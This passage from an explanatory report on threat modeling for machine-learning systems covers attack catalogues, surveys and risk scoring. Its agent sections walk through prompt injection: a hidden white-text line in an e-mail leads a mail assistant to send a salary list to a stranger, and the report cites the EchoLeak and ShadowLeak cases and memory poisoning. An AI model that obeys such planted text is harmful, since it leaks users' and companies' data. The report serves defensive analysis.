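The clearest figures on the shortage of expertise come from *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), which predates the objection. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Only 5 of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer about their own systems, 22 did not secure them against adversarial attacks.

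Many of the security analysts assumed that widely used libraries such as TensorFlow already protected models from manipulation. One was more worried about phishing and malware, and thought attacks on models looked "futuristic". The sample leaned towards organisations that should have known more than most, with ten in cybersecurity and another twelve in fields such as healthcare, government and banking. Other organisations therefore probably knew no more about these attacks.

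The interviewers also asked which attack would affect the organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, and only two chose adversarial examples, the inputs used in evasion. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues suggest that poisoning may have drawn interest because Microsoft's chatbot Tay is so well known. If so, a team without a list of attacks may focus on whichever attack has been in the news.

Newer evidence about what analysts know is limited. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals. Concern about attacks on models had a statistically significant association with education (p = 0.035) and work experience (p = 0.017) in security, but not with education (p = 0.056) or work experience (p = 0.101) in machine learning. With only 12 people, one or two different answers could have changed these results.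 Kakkad and colleagues recruited some of the participants through a 2023 conference, so the survey may describe the situation in 2023 better than in 2026.

### ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and the OWASP lists

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues proposed a searchable repository of attacks on machine learning. They wanted it to extend ATT&CK, a knowledge base of attackers' behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK divides this behaviour into tactics, which are aims such as getting into a network, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. Industry and academic groups copied this layout in a matrix of attacks on machine learning, which MITRE now publishes as ATLAS.

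ATLAS contained 30 techniques and 15 case studies in October 2021 (MITRE, *October 2021* release notes), and 66 techniques and 33 case studies by September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS* gives a figure of roughly 101 techniques for the May 2026 release, or about 170 including sub-techniques, which are more specific versions. EC-Council, a training organisation, gives the same total and 57 case studies. ATLAS has probably grown since, because MITRE now updates it monthly (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026).

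Some of the entries in these counts describe ordinary intrusions rather than attacks on models, because the 2021 edition took 14 of its 16 tactics and several of its techniques from ATT&CK. Much of the newer material concerns language models and agents, so it is little help to someone analysing a fraud filter. But the main attacks on a fraud filter were in ATLAS early on. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) already used ATLAS entries for evading a model, extracting a model and inferring who is in the training data. Some of the knowledge that Marchal and colleagues found analysts lacked was therefore available in 2022 to anyone who knew to look in ATLAS.

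An analyst of filter B, the payments company's fraud model, would find membership inference in ATLAS as a form of exfiltration through a model's query interface. This connects the attack to the arrow in the data flow diagram that carries scores back to the shops. The analyst can then ask what those scores reveal, a question the term "information disclosure" might not have prompted.

The NIST taxonomy is more useful for understanding how the attack works. Its 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, describes the dishonest shop's method of comparing a record's loss with a threshold. Marchal and colleagues had only an early draft, which classified attacks by target, technique and the attacker's knowledge of the system.

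OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is much shorter, and a team can discuss all of it in one meeting. It covers applications built on language models, so it isn't the right list for filter B. A separate OWASP guide, the AI Exchange, covers AI systems more generally.

With several catalogues available, a security team may consult only the one it already uses. The 2020 proposal to extend ATT&CK would have given analysts a single view of conventional attacks and attacks on models. MITRE has moved some way towards this by adding techniques focused on AI to ATT&CK itself in the October 2026 release (*Updates*, 2026). ATLAS is still not standard everywhere. In April 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks rated it "Assess", meaning worth exploring, in its *MITRE ATLAS* entry. Thoughtworks had found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise.

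### What a case study adds to a diagram

In one ATLAS case, Microsoft's security testers and machine learning specialists attacked the company's live Azure machine learning service as an exercise. Tidjon and Khomh divide the attack into six stages. The last column of the table shows where an analyst might find each stage by applying STRIDE to a diagram of the service.

| Tactic | What the team did | Where STRIDE might lead to it |
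|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Collected Microsoft's publications on model architectures and open-source models | Nowhere, because the publications are outside the diagram |
| Initial access | Entered the internal network with valid accounts | Spoofing of an employee |
| Collection | Found the training data and the model file | Information disclosure from the data stores |
| Attack staging | Used the data and the model to craft misleading inputs | Nowhere, because attackers can do this on their own computers |
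| Model access | Reached the service through an exposed query interface | The flow of queries across a trust boundary |
| Impact | Submitted the inputs and disrupted the service | Denial of service against the running model |

An analyst who had never heard of adversarial examples could still find the stolen account and the exposed files. They would probably record the theft of the model as a loss of intellectual property and list disruption of the service separately, perhaps thinking of a flood of traffic. The case study connects these two threats, because someone who has the model file can work out which inputs the live service will get wrong. Protecting the file therefore also protects the predictions.

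An attack tree could show this connection by placing the theft and the crafted inputs under an AND node, since this version of the attack needs both. But the analyst would first have to know about the connection. STRIDE-per-element makes it harder to notice because the analyst examines the data store and the running model separately.

The case study also shows the team more places where it could stop the attack. Without the file, the testers would have had to find misleading inputs another way, such as by sending the service many queries, which the company could limit or monitor. A team that thinks only about the final stage may spend its whole budget on making the model harder to mislead.

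### Deciding which attacks apply

Software can partly automate matching a catalogue to a diagram. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool that combines ATLAS, the OWASP AI Exchange and ENISA's list. The user draws the system with 72 special symbols for assets such as training data and models. The tool then looks up the attacks recorded for each asset. For example, if the diagram includes training data from an untrusted party, the tool can suggest poisoning.

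An analyst still has to review the suggestions, because not all of them apply or matter equally. For example, two companies could draw their systems with the same symbols even though only one lets the public query its model. To choose between suggestions, the analyst needs to know what an attacker can see and change, and how many queries the system will answer.

To collect this information about real systems, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked directly with AI, mostly in Europe and North America. They asked what access third parties had to the participants' data and models. Each of the six attacks they studied was possible against some of the systems, but the number of systems varied widely between attacks.

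| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Participants who gave third parties this access |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor through training data | Training data and the ability to submit inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion with full knowledge of the model | The model itself and the ability to submit inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion without the model | The ability to submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | The ability to submit inputs and see the outputs | 35.3% |
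| Membership inference | The ability to submit inputs and see the outputs | 37.3% |

Limits on queries rule out some of the attacks this access would otherwise allow. Grosse and colleagues compared 11 papers on evasion without access to the model, and the attacks in eight of them needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of participants set a limit in that range. Most of the others who answered allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. The researchers who copied a credit risk model used 1,150 queries, and at most about 24% of participants would have allowed a third party that many. All these teams can learn about model extraction from a catalogue entry, but many could reasonably give the attack a low priority.

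These figures probably underestimate the risk to a company like the one that runs filter B. The questionnaire counted clients as people within a company rather than as third parties, and the dishonest shop is a client. A company that gives third parties no access may still answer thousands of queries a day from its clients.

The survey also shows why analysts shouldn't judge an attack by access permissions alone. Of the participants, 71.6% said that third parties couldn't access their training data, but 10% of this group took more than three-quarters of the data from public sources. An attacker could poison such data at its source without touching the company's storage, so an analyst needs to know where the data came from before ruling out poisoning.

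Knowing about attacks may not be enough to change how people build systems. Grosse and colleagues found no relationship between participants' knowledge of AI security and the access their systems allowed. The reason isn't clear from the survey. Some participants may have had no say in the design, or their business may have depended on letting outsiders use the model.

Even a team that judges every catalogue entry correctly is limited to attacks that somebody has recorded. ATLAS gained about 35 techniques between September 2025 and May 2026, so a threat model based on the older release may have gaps. MITRE has started to publish rapid reports on major incidents, which shortens the delay in sharing new attacks but can't remove it. A team therefore has to return to the catalogue from time to time, even if its system hasn't changed.

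### How much of what attackers do is conventional?

The shortage of machine learning expertise would matter less if most attackers relied on stolen passwords and unpatched software, because ordinary threat modeling already covers those. Several studies offer evidence about which methods attackers use, but they mix real attacks with demonstrations and laboratory research.

Tidjon and Khomh describe their 89 attack scenarios as "real-world". They took 15 from ATLAS, 14 from research papers, and 60 from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports. Their main table of tactics covers only 37 scenarios, including just eight from the news reports, because they could identify tactics in few of those reports and combined similar ones. Some of the eight weren't attacks on machine learning. In one, criminals cloned a company director's voice to steal $35 million. Another was the theft of $50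 million from The DAO, a cryptocurrency fund.

The most common tactic in the table is attack staging, which includes crafting misleading inputs and training a copy of the target model. It appears in 30 of the 37 scenarios, but 14 of these are the research papers, all of which describe attacks on models. Initial access, which covers how an attacker gets into a system, appears in 6 of the 15 ATLAS cases, 2 of the 8 news reports and none of the papers. Researchers can test an attack on a model without first breaking into a company. The overall proportions therefore depend heavily on how many papers Tidjon and Khomh included, and they are a poor guide to what criminals do.

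Only some of the ATLAS attacks came from real adversaries. Twitter users corrupted Tay, but Microsoft's own staff carried out the Azure attack, and a university research group copied the translation services in another case. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews the ATLAS cases and points out that academics performed some of the attacks without malice, so it is unclear who would want to carry them out maliciously. At least one case is entirely conventional in Tidjon and Khomh's table, where the only tactic listed for the facial recognition company Clearview AI is initial access through a misconfigured system.

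In September 2025, MITRE added a maturity level to each technique, and users can now filter the matrix by it. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The levels help analysts separate laboratory results from better-established threats, but they don't show how often attackers use a technique.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics. Many published attacks instead depend on calculating a gradient, which shows how to change an input to push a model towards a wrong answer. Their evidence includes 100 phishing pages that got past a commercial detector. Two researchers examined each page and tried to infer how its creator had fooled the detector. According to *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), 25 of the pages changed the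 style of the imitated company's name and 11 stretched its logo.

This is better evidence about criminals than the 89 scenarios, because criminals made the pages. But the researchers couldn't ask the attackers about their methods, so they had to guess. All the pages also came from one company's detector, which had analysed them badly, so they can't be used to estimate how common such tricks are compared with stolen passwords or malware.

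A simple attack can still be unconventional. Stretching a logo takes no mathematics, but it works only because the detector has learned to recognise logos imperfectly. A security team that thinks only of passwords and software bugs would overlook it as easily as a gradient-based attack. Apruzzese and colleagues give teams a good reason to worry less about advanced mathematics, but analysts still have to ask how someone might fool the model.

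Machine learning software does contain conventional flaws. Tidjon and Khomh searched popular code repositories for published vulnerabilities and found that denial of service and buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, were among the most frequent. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected software and hardware flaws that affect systems made of several models and arranged them according to ATT&CK. In one of their examples, a malicious prompt triggers a bug that makes a software library read the same area of memory so often that neighbouring bits flip. Those bits belong to the model's parameters, so the model starts to misclassify objects. Both studies are good reasons to keep using STRIDE on the software around a model, but they count weaknesses and possible attacks rather than incidents, so they can't show what share of attackers exploit these flaws.

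Newer publications have not filled this gap. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to get past a network intrusion detector, but adds no incidents of its own. It gives three reasons to think this is still true: outsiders can't see such a detector's parameters, the detector isn't designed to answer their queries, and they can't alter network traffic as freely as the pixels of an image.

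The October 2026 release of ATT&CK includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, but the attackers used AI as a tool, as did the criminals who cloned the director's voice. Cunningham and Dotter report more than 20 new ATLAS case studies without saying how many involved real attackers. For filter B, the phishing pages are a reason to start with manipulations that any shop could try by hand, such as splitting a payment or changing the order of purchases, before considering attacks that require a copy of the model.

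## What changes when a model follows instructions and uses tools?

Filter B can only return a score, but a language model with tools can also act on what it reads. A tool is a function that the surrounding program runs when the model calls it, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. An agent is a system whose model chooses its own tool calls. A data flow diagram can show all the parts of an agent, but showing who controls them is harder, because text that enters as data can determine what the agent does.

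### Data and instructions in one stream

Conventional threat modeling assumes that a program can keep untrusted input separate from its instructions. If an employee types "approve this claim" into a comment field on an expenses website, the website stores the text without approving the claim. Developers sometimes fail to maintain this separation, but conventional software makes it possible. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as a single sequence of text, so a sentence in a document can influence its output just as the developer's instructions can.

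Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, published in February 2026, lists three characteristics that distinguish AI systems from the software threat modeling was developed for. They are nondeterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs. They have an instruction-following bias, because developers optimise models to be helpful and compliant. They also expand through tools and memory, so a failure can spread quickly from one component to others. The guidance also covers users' overreliance on wrong answers, which can cause harm without an attacker.

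Nondeterminism mainly makes testing harder, because a hidden instruction that fails in nine tests may work in the tenth. A model that always gave the same answer could still follow a hidden instruction. The instruction-following bias gives an attacker control, and the tools determine how much harm the attacker can do. An attacker might use a model that can only write summaries to mislead its user. If the model can also send mail, the attacker might get the user's files too.

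Microsoft therefore wants teams to treat prompt assembly as "a first-class security boundary". Prompt assembly collects instructions, documents and earlier conversation and joins them into the text that the model receives. An agent loses the boundary between the texts inside its prompt, but its servers, accounts and networks still have theirs. A related Microsoft post from the same month goes too far when it describes AI systems as collapsing the clear trust boundaries of conventional software.

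### An assistant that reads and sends mail

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can search a user's mailbox, read messages and send mail. One user, Maria, works in personnel. The diagram has two external entities (Maria and her outside correspondents), three processes (the mail server, the assistant program and the language model) and one data store, the mailbox.

Nine data flows connect them. The server receives mail from outside and stores it in the mailbox. Maria sends a request to the assistant program, which fetches messages from the mailbox and passes a prompt to the model. The model returns an answer or a tool call. The program then replies to Maria or sends a message to the server, which delivers it outside the company. One trust boundary separates the outside correspondents from the company, and another separates Maria's computer from the company's servers.

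STRIDE's table gives 52 combinations of element and threat type for this diagram. These are some of the threats an analyst might write down without knowing anything about language models:

| Element | Threats that ordinary STRIDE suggests |
|---|---|
| Outside correspondent | Someone forges a supplier's address, or a supplier denies having sent a message |
| Maria | Someone uses her stolen password, or she denies having asked the assistant to send something |
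| Mailbox | An intruder reads, alters or deletes stored mail |
| Mail server | A flood of messages stops delivery |
| Assistant program | A bug in its handling of attachments lets an attacker run code with its rights |
| Language model | A false server answers in its place, or someone replaces the model file |
| Data flows | Someone on the network reads or changes a message, a prompt or a tool call |

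All of these are worth preventing. But a stranger can obtain a confidential file from Maria's mailbox without doing any of them:

1. The stranger e-mails Maria a question about an invoice. A line of white text tells the assistant to find the latest salary list and send it to the stranger. Anyone may write to Maria.
2. The server puts the message in her mailbox, as it does with other mail.
3. Maria asks for a summary of her new messages. The assistant may read them on her behalf.
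4. The assistant program joins the developer's instructions, Maria's request and the messages into one prompt, which is its normal job.
5. The model returns a call to search for the salary list, which Maria may read, and then a call to send it.
6. The program makes both calls. The server accepts the outgoing message because the assistant is using Maria's account, and Maria may write to anyone.

Nobody stole a password or altered a message in transit. Each access check tests whether Maria has the right to take an action, which she does, but not whether the action was her idea.

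An investigator could even wrongly blame Maria, since the logs show her account sending the salary list. STRIDE's repudiation category covers people who falsely deny what they did, but Maria would be telling the truth and might be unable to prove it. The company would need a record of which messages were in the prompt when the model made the tool call. Microsoft recommends logging prompts and context so that investigators can trace actions to particular inputs.

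*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a similar flaw in a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's mail and files. Researchers at Aim Security showed that one incoming e-mail could make Copilot leak internal data the next time an employee asked it a related question, without the employee clicking on anything. Copilot couldn't send mail, so the data left by another route. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

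*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses this case together with ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's research agent connected to Gmail, and notes that "every component can appear legitimate in isolation". In ShadowLeak, the data left from the provider's servers, so it might never have appeared in the logs of the user's browser or company. A company that draws the provider as an external entity may leave that flow out of its diagram, because it runs between two external entities.

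### Drawing the context window

The ordinary diagram reveals part of the mail attack. An analyst who considers information disclosure for outgoing mail will note that confidential files could reach an outsider, perhaps through a careless employee. If the analyst also considers elevation of privilege for the assistant program, they might see that an outsider could gain Maria's reading rights. But the analyst has no reason to connect either threat with the text of an incoming message. In the e-mail processing system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues analysed, a STRIDE-based method missed prompt injection even though it had already been extended with several attacks on machine learning.

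The connection happens in the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. In the diagram above, the context window is only the content of an arrow from the assistant program to the model. Both ends of the arrow belong to the company and lie inside the same boundary, so a team that skips internal flows never examines it. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) also skips internal flows in a healthcare system. Doing so would be a serious mistake for Maria's assistant, but it is less dangerous in the healthcare system because the program that coordinates requests and the interaction with the model have separate boundaries there.

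The problem is much easier to see when the context window is drawn as a data store. Four arrows lead into it, for the developer's instructions, Maria's request, outside email and the results of tool calls. STRIDE lists tampering as a threat to every data store, so the analyst has to ask who can write to this one. Anyone who knows Maria's address can, by sending her an email. The analyst still needs to be told that the model may obey what a stranger writes there, but this can be explained in one sentence.

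The context window needs no new symbol, which supports Shostack's view that the existing notation is sufficient. The team only has to draw the window separately instead of treating it as part of an arrow, as it normally would. *AGATE* (2026) does this by modeling an agent in three layers: the context, the software that assembles it and makes the tool calls, and the files, credentials and other assets that the calls affect. Nothing in retrieved documents, tool descriptions or messages from other agents counts as authorisation, and neither does the model's own statement that somebody has approved an action.

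*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when it applied STRIDE to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's own computer. Zhang and colleagues split tampering in two, because untrusted text can enter the prompt and untrusted data can steer a tool, and different code has to prevent each. All the stages between input and action run with the same privileges, so an analyst who draws boundaries only where privileges change would find none between them. Zhang and colleagues instead drew boundaries according to the kind of data and operation. At the boundary where text enters the prompt, they ask whether the text is safe to place among trusted instructions.

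Zhang and colleagues turned the resulting categories into search rules for two programs that scan source code for flaws. On 217 published OpenClaw vulnerabilities set aside for testing, one scanner's detection rate rose from 21.7% to 66.8% and the other's from 13.8% to 75.1%. In live code, the rules also raised many alarms that people had to check by hand. These results are good evidence that STRIDE can guide a search for flaws in the code around a model. They have little bearing on the mail attack, because that code may work as its developers intended during the attack, and the study excludes failures that depend on the model's judgment.

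### Why prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection

When security engineers first hear about the white text, they often think of SQL injection. Programs use a language called SQL to send commands to a database. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a command, the visitor can type SQL and the database will run it. In both attacks, somebody supplies data that the system treats as an instruction.

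The standard fix for SQL injection is a parameterised query. The developer writes the command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets that text as part of the command. An analyst who finds a possible SQL injection can recommend parameterised queries and consider the threat resolved once the developers use them.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the same for language models. A database handles commands and values differently, but a language model only predicts the next token, or piece of text, from all the text so far. Developers can lower the chance of an attack by marking some of the text as data or training the model to give it less weight, but neither measure separates commands from data inside the model. He thinks it very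 possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

Tests of such measures support him. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks got past a combination of two of them every time and defeated 12 others about as easily. Newer models resist simple attacks better. In *AutoDojo* (2026), fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro even without a defence. A filter reduced this to zero, but the agent then completed only 54.4% of ordinary tasks, down from 89.5%. Attacks that *AutoDojo* adapted to the target still succeeded in 8.2% of cases. That rate may be tolerable for a shopping assistant, but a stranger can write to everyone in Maria's company and needs only one attack to succeed.

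The risk also depends on how much the user leaves the agent to decide. On *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, adapted attacks against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent and 13.9% when the user specified the task fully. "Deal with my mail" is therefore a riskier request than "summarise today's messages", although both appear as the same arrow in the diagram.

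The comparison with SQL injection still helps an analyst answer "What can go wrong?", because it directs attention to places where outsiders' text reaches something that follows commands. It is misleading about what to do in response. People also want different things from the two systems. Customers don't want a database to run what they type into a form as commands, but Maria may well ask her assistant to follow the instructions in a colleague's e-mail, and even a perfect separation of data from instructions would interfere with that.

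### The confused deputy

David C prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program with more authority than its user, who tricks it into misusing that authority. Suppose a backup program is allowed to read every file in a company. A clerk who can't open the payroll file tells the program to copy it into the clerk's own folder, and it does. The usual fix is to make the program check the clerk's access rights before it copies anything.

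The mail assistant is the deputy in the attack on Maria, and the stranger uses it to act with Maria's authority. The usual fix fails here because the program can't reliably tell whether a tool call came from Maria's request or the stranger's message. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason and wants developers to limit what a confused model can do. He passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an assistant that had just read the stranger's message couldn't search Maria's mailbox, because the stranger can't.

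Brauchler (2025), in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, applies the same principle to trust, arguing that a model deserves exactly as much trust as its least trusted input. Analysts can apply this to the old diagram by assuming that whoever wrote the least trusted text in the prompt controls the model's output, and treating every tool call as a request from that person. The arrow from the model to the assistant program then crosses a trust boundary, and the usual questions about spoofing, disclosure and excessive rights lead to the salary list.

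But the trust boundary isn't always in the same place. Brauchler points out that a model inherits its level of trust when it receives a prompt. If Maria asks the assistant to draft a birthday greeting, everything in the prompt comes from her and the developers, so the model's calls can be trusted as much as she is. That is no longer true once a stranger's message enters the context. A diagram has one line for both situations, so a cautious team has to draw it as if the stranger's message were there.

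Least privilege, the principle of giving each component only the rights it needs, is another old idea that helps. The company could let the assistant save drafts but not send them, or send mail only to colleagues. Either measure would stop this leak, even if the model followed the hidden line. But if Maria had to approve every message, she might stop reading the requests, as people tend to do when they see too many.

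### A defence based on information flow control

Information flow control, which dates from the 1970s, is a less drastic answer. The system labels data and checks the labels before it acts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent built on this principle at Microsoft.

FIDES gives each piece of data one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Data derived from several sources is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read it. For example, if Maria, Ben and Chen may read one document, and Ben, Chen and Dana may read another, only Ben and Chen may read a text based on both.

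Ordinary program code, not the model, then applies two policies. The first allows a tool call with important consequences only if the decision to make it came from trusted data. The second allows the agent to send data only to people permitted to read it. Either policy would stop the agent from sending the salary list, because the decision to send it came from a stranger's message and the stranger isn't permitted to read it.

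The rule about trusted decisions, if applied simply, would also block legitimate tasks. Suppose Maria asks the assistant to summarize a project's e-mails and send the summary to her manager. Once the model has read the e-mails, its context is untrusted and it can no longer send anything. FIDES avoids this by storing the e-mails in a variable, a named container whose content the main model doesn't see. A separate model without tools writes the summary and puts it in another variable, and the main model sends that variable's content to the manager. An instruction hidden in the e-mails can still corrupt the summary, but it can't change the recipient or make the assistant send another message.

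Some tasks depend on what an e-mail contains, such as creating a calendar entry if somebody has proposed a meeting. For these tasks, FIDES can restrict the separate model to answering yes or no. An attacker can still make the answer wrong but can't use it to pass on a new instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attackers' goals, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes in the last case, which they examined and judged harmless or wrongly scored. The checks alone also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, so the variables mainly serve to save useful work. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody attacked:

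| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent without checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completes about 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completes 50%. Many of the lost banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

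The result of zero depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would come from. Maria's company would have to decide which fields to trust without knowing this, and a wrongly trusted field would let an attack through. The design also assumes that the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy. Somebody therefore has to work out where untrusted data enters, what each tool can do and who may read what. A conventional threat model already records much of this.

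Comparing FIDES with an unrestricted agent is also somewhat unfair, because many real agents ask a person before they take important actions. Kolluri and colleagues counted only tasks completed without approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask about every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks this way, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for a new version that takes the policies into account when it plans. The new version can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an e-mail lists ten jobs, Maria could approve the e-mail once instead of approving ten actions.

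### Memory and cooperating agents

Many assistants save notes between conversations. Suppose a stranger claims in a message that the company's auditor has a new address, and the assistant saves this as a fact about Maria's contacts. Three weeks later, Maria asks it to send the accounts to the auditor. The stranger's message is no longer in the context, and the false address looks like any other saved fact.

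An analyst who draws the memory as a data store will consider tampering and may find this threat. But the diagram doesn't show that an instruction can enter on one day and take effect on another, or that a note may have come from an outsider. Label checks have the same problem unless the system saves the label with the note. *SPA* (2026) applies information flow control to agents that keep data between requests. In its tests on single requests, the checks reduced successful attacks from 0.4% to zero, but completed tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0%.

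Several cooperating agents can create an attack path that no single agent has. Suppose Maria's assistant reads outside mail but can't make payments, while a separate finance agent can pay bills but never reads that mail. Each looks safe in its own review. If the assistant may pass requests to the finance agent, a stranger's text can reach the payment system. *SafeFlow* (2026) covers such cases, in which every step is plausible and the danger is visible only when someone views the messages and delegated tasks together. STRIDE-per-element examines one element at a time, so the team also has to trace whole paths from outsiders to important actions. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends defining trust and permissions between agents explicitly, which would at least make the team decide whether the finance agent should accept the assistant's requests.

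The diagram may also become outdated while the system is running. According to *A Taxonomy of Attack Vectors and Defense Strategies for Agentic Supply Chain Runtime* (2026), developers of conventional software declare its libraries before release, but agents pick up data and tools as they work, so nobody can list all their dependencies in advance. *Agentproof* (2026) reports that some frameworks even let a running system add agents or change the order of work, which may invalidate guarantees established at deployment. It proposes checking the system again after each change or forbidding such changes.

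Design-time analysis can still help. *ACaM* (2026) analyses agents before deployment by building a graph of what their tools can do, including the model's choice between them. A team can apply the same idea by drawing every call the model could make, including unexpected ones. The number of paths grows quickly, since ten tools give 90 ordered pairs, but the team can start with pairs in which one tool reads private data and the next sends data out. Some teams will prefer threat categories made for agents, such as the one that *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds to STRIDE. With either approach, the team has to repeat the analysis when someone connects a new tool. If the agent can connect tools by itself, the company also needs checks that run before each call, as in FIDES.

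## Can the usual risk scores rank threats to machine learning?

After listing threats, a team must decide which to deal with first, often by scoring each one. The usual scoring formulas work for machine learning, but analysts often lack good numbers to put into them and have to estimate how reliably an attack works and how much harm it does. Some of the standard questions also have the same answer for nearly every attack on a model, so they do little to help rank them.

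### How the scores work

DREAD adds up or averages five ratings, such as damage and exploitability. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) measures how severe a known vulnerability is, from 0 to 10. The analyst answers fixed questions, each answer has a number, and a formula combines the numbers. For a flaw that affects only one system, version 3.1 uses these formulas:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × complexity × privileges × user interaction

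Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

*C*, *I* and *A* are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score is the sum of exploitability and impact, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

For example, the dishonest shop can attempt membership inference against filter B over a network (0.85), without much difficulty (0.77), from an ordinary account (0.62) and without another user's help (0.85). Exploitability is therefore 2.835. The score is 6.5 if the analyst considers the loss of confidentiality high (0.56) and 4.3 if the analyst considers it low (0.22). The score doesn't include how often the shop's guesses are right, although this largely determines how much customers lose.

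Other methods multiply impact by likelihood. With real figures, the product is an expected loss, so a 10% yearly chance of losing €50,000 counts as €5,000 a year. Teams without such figures often rate both as low, medium or high and look up the priority in a table.

### DREAD at the solar plant

In *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, Mauri and Damiani used DREAD to score three threats to the system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations.

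| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as one of the two platforms | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Tampering with the training data | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Slowing the model down | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.2 |

All three threats count as medium risks. Slowing the model down ranks above tampering with the training data, even though tampering has the higher damage rating. Tampering scores lower mainly on affected users and reproducibility. But low reproducibility does little to limit the harm from tampering, because an intruder who changes the labels once, before training, may cause the model to miss the same fault whenever that fault occurs.

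The scores are also so close together that moderate disagreement between raters could change the ranking. Changing one factor by two points moves the average by 0.4, which is the gap between the first two threats. Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and can be inconsistent, and they use DREAD only for a quick preliminary assessment. Microsoft stopped using DREAD for much the same reason, so the problem isn't specific to machine learning.

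### Scoring 56 attacks on language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested conventional scales on 56 attacks against language models, eight from each of seven types. The types included prompt injection, model extraction, poisoning and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards). They scored each attack with DREAD, CVSS, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC, a decision tree for deciding how urgently a software supplier should act, from "Defer" to "Immediate".

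The raters were three AI systems: GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI. Mansour Bahar and Wazan reviewed the systems' reasoning, challenged answers that looked mistaken, and then averaged the ratings. They had first tried the method on nine conventional vulnerabilities with published scores. The raters matched every CVSS answer for seven of the nine, but every SSVC answer for only one. Even the CVSS result may overstate the raters' accuracy, because the published scores could have been in the models' training data.

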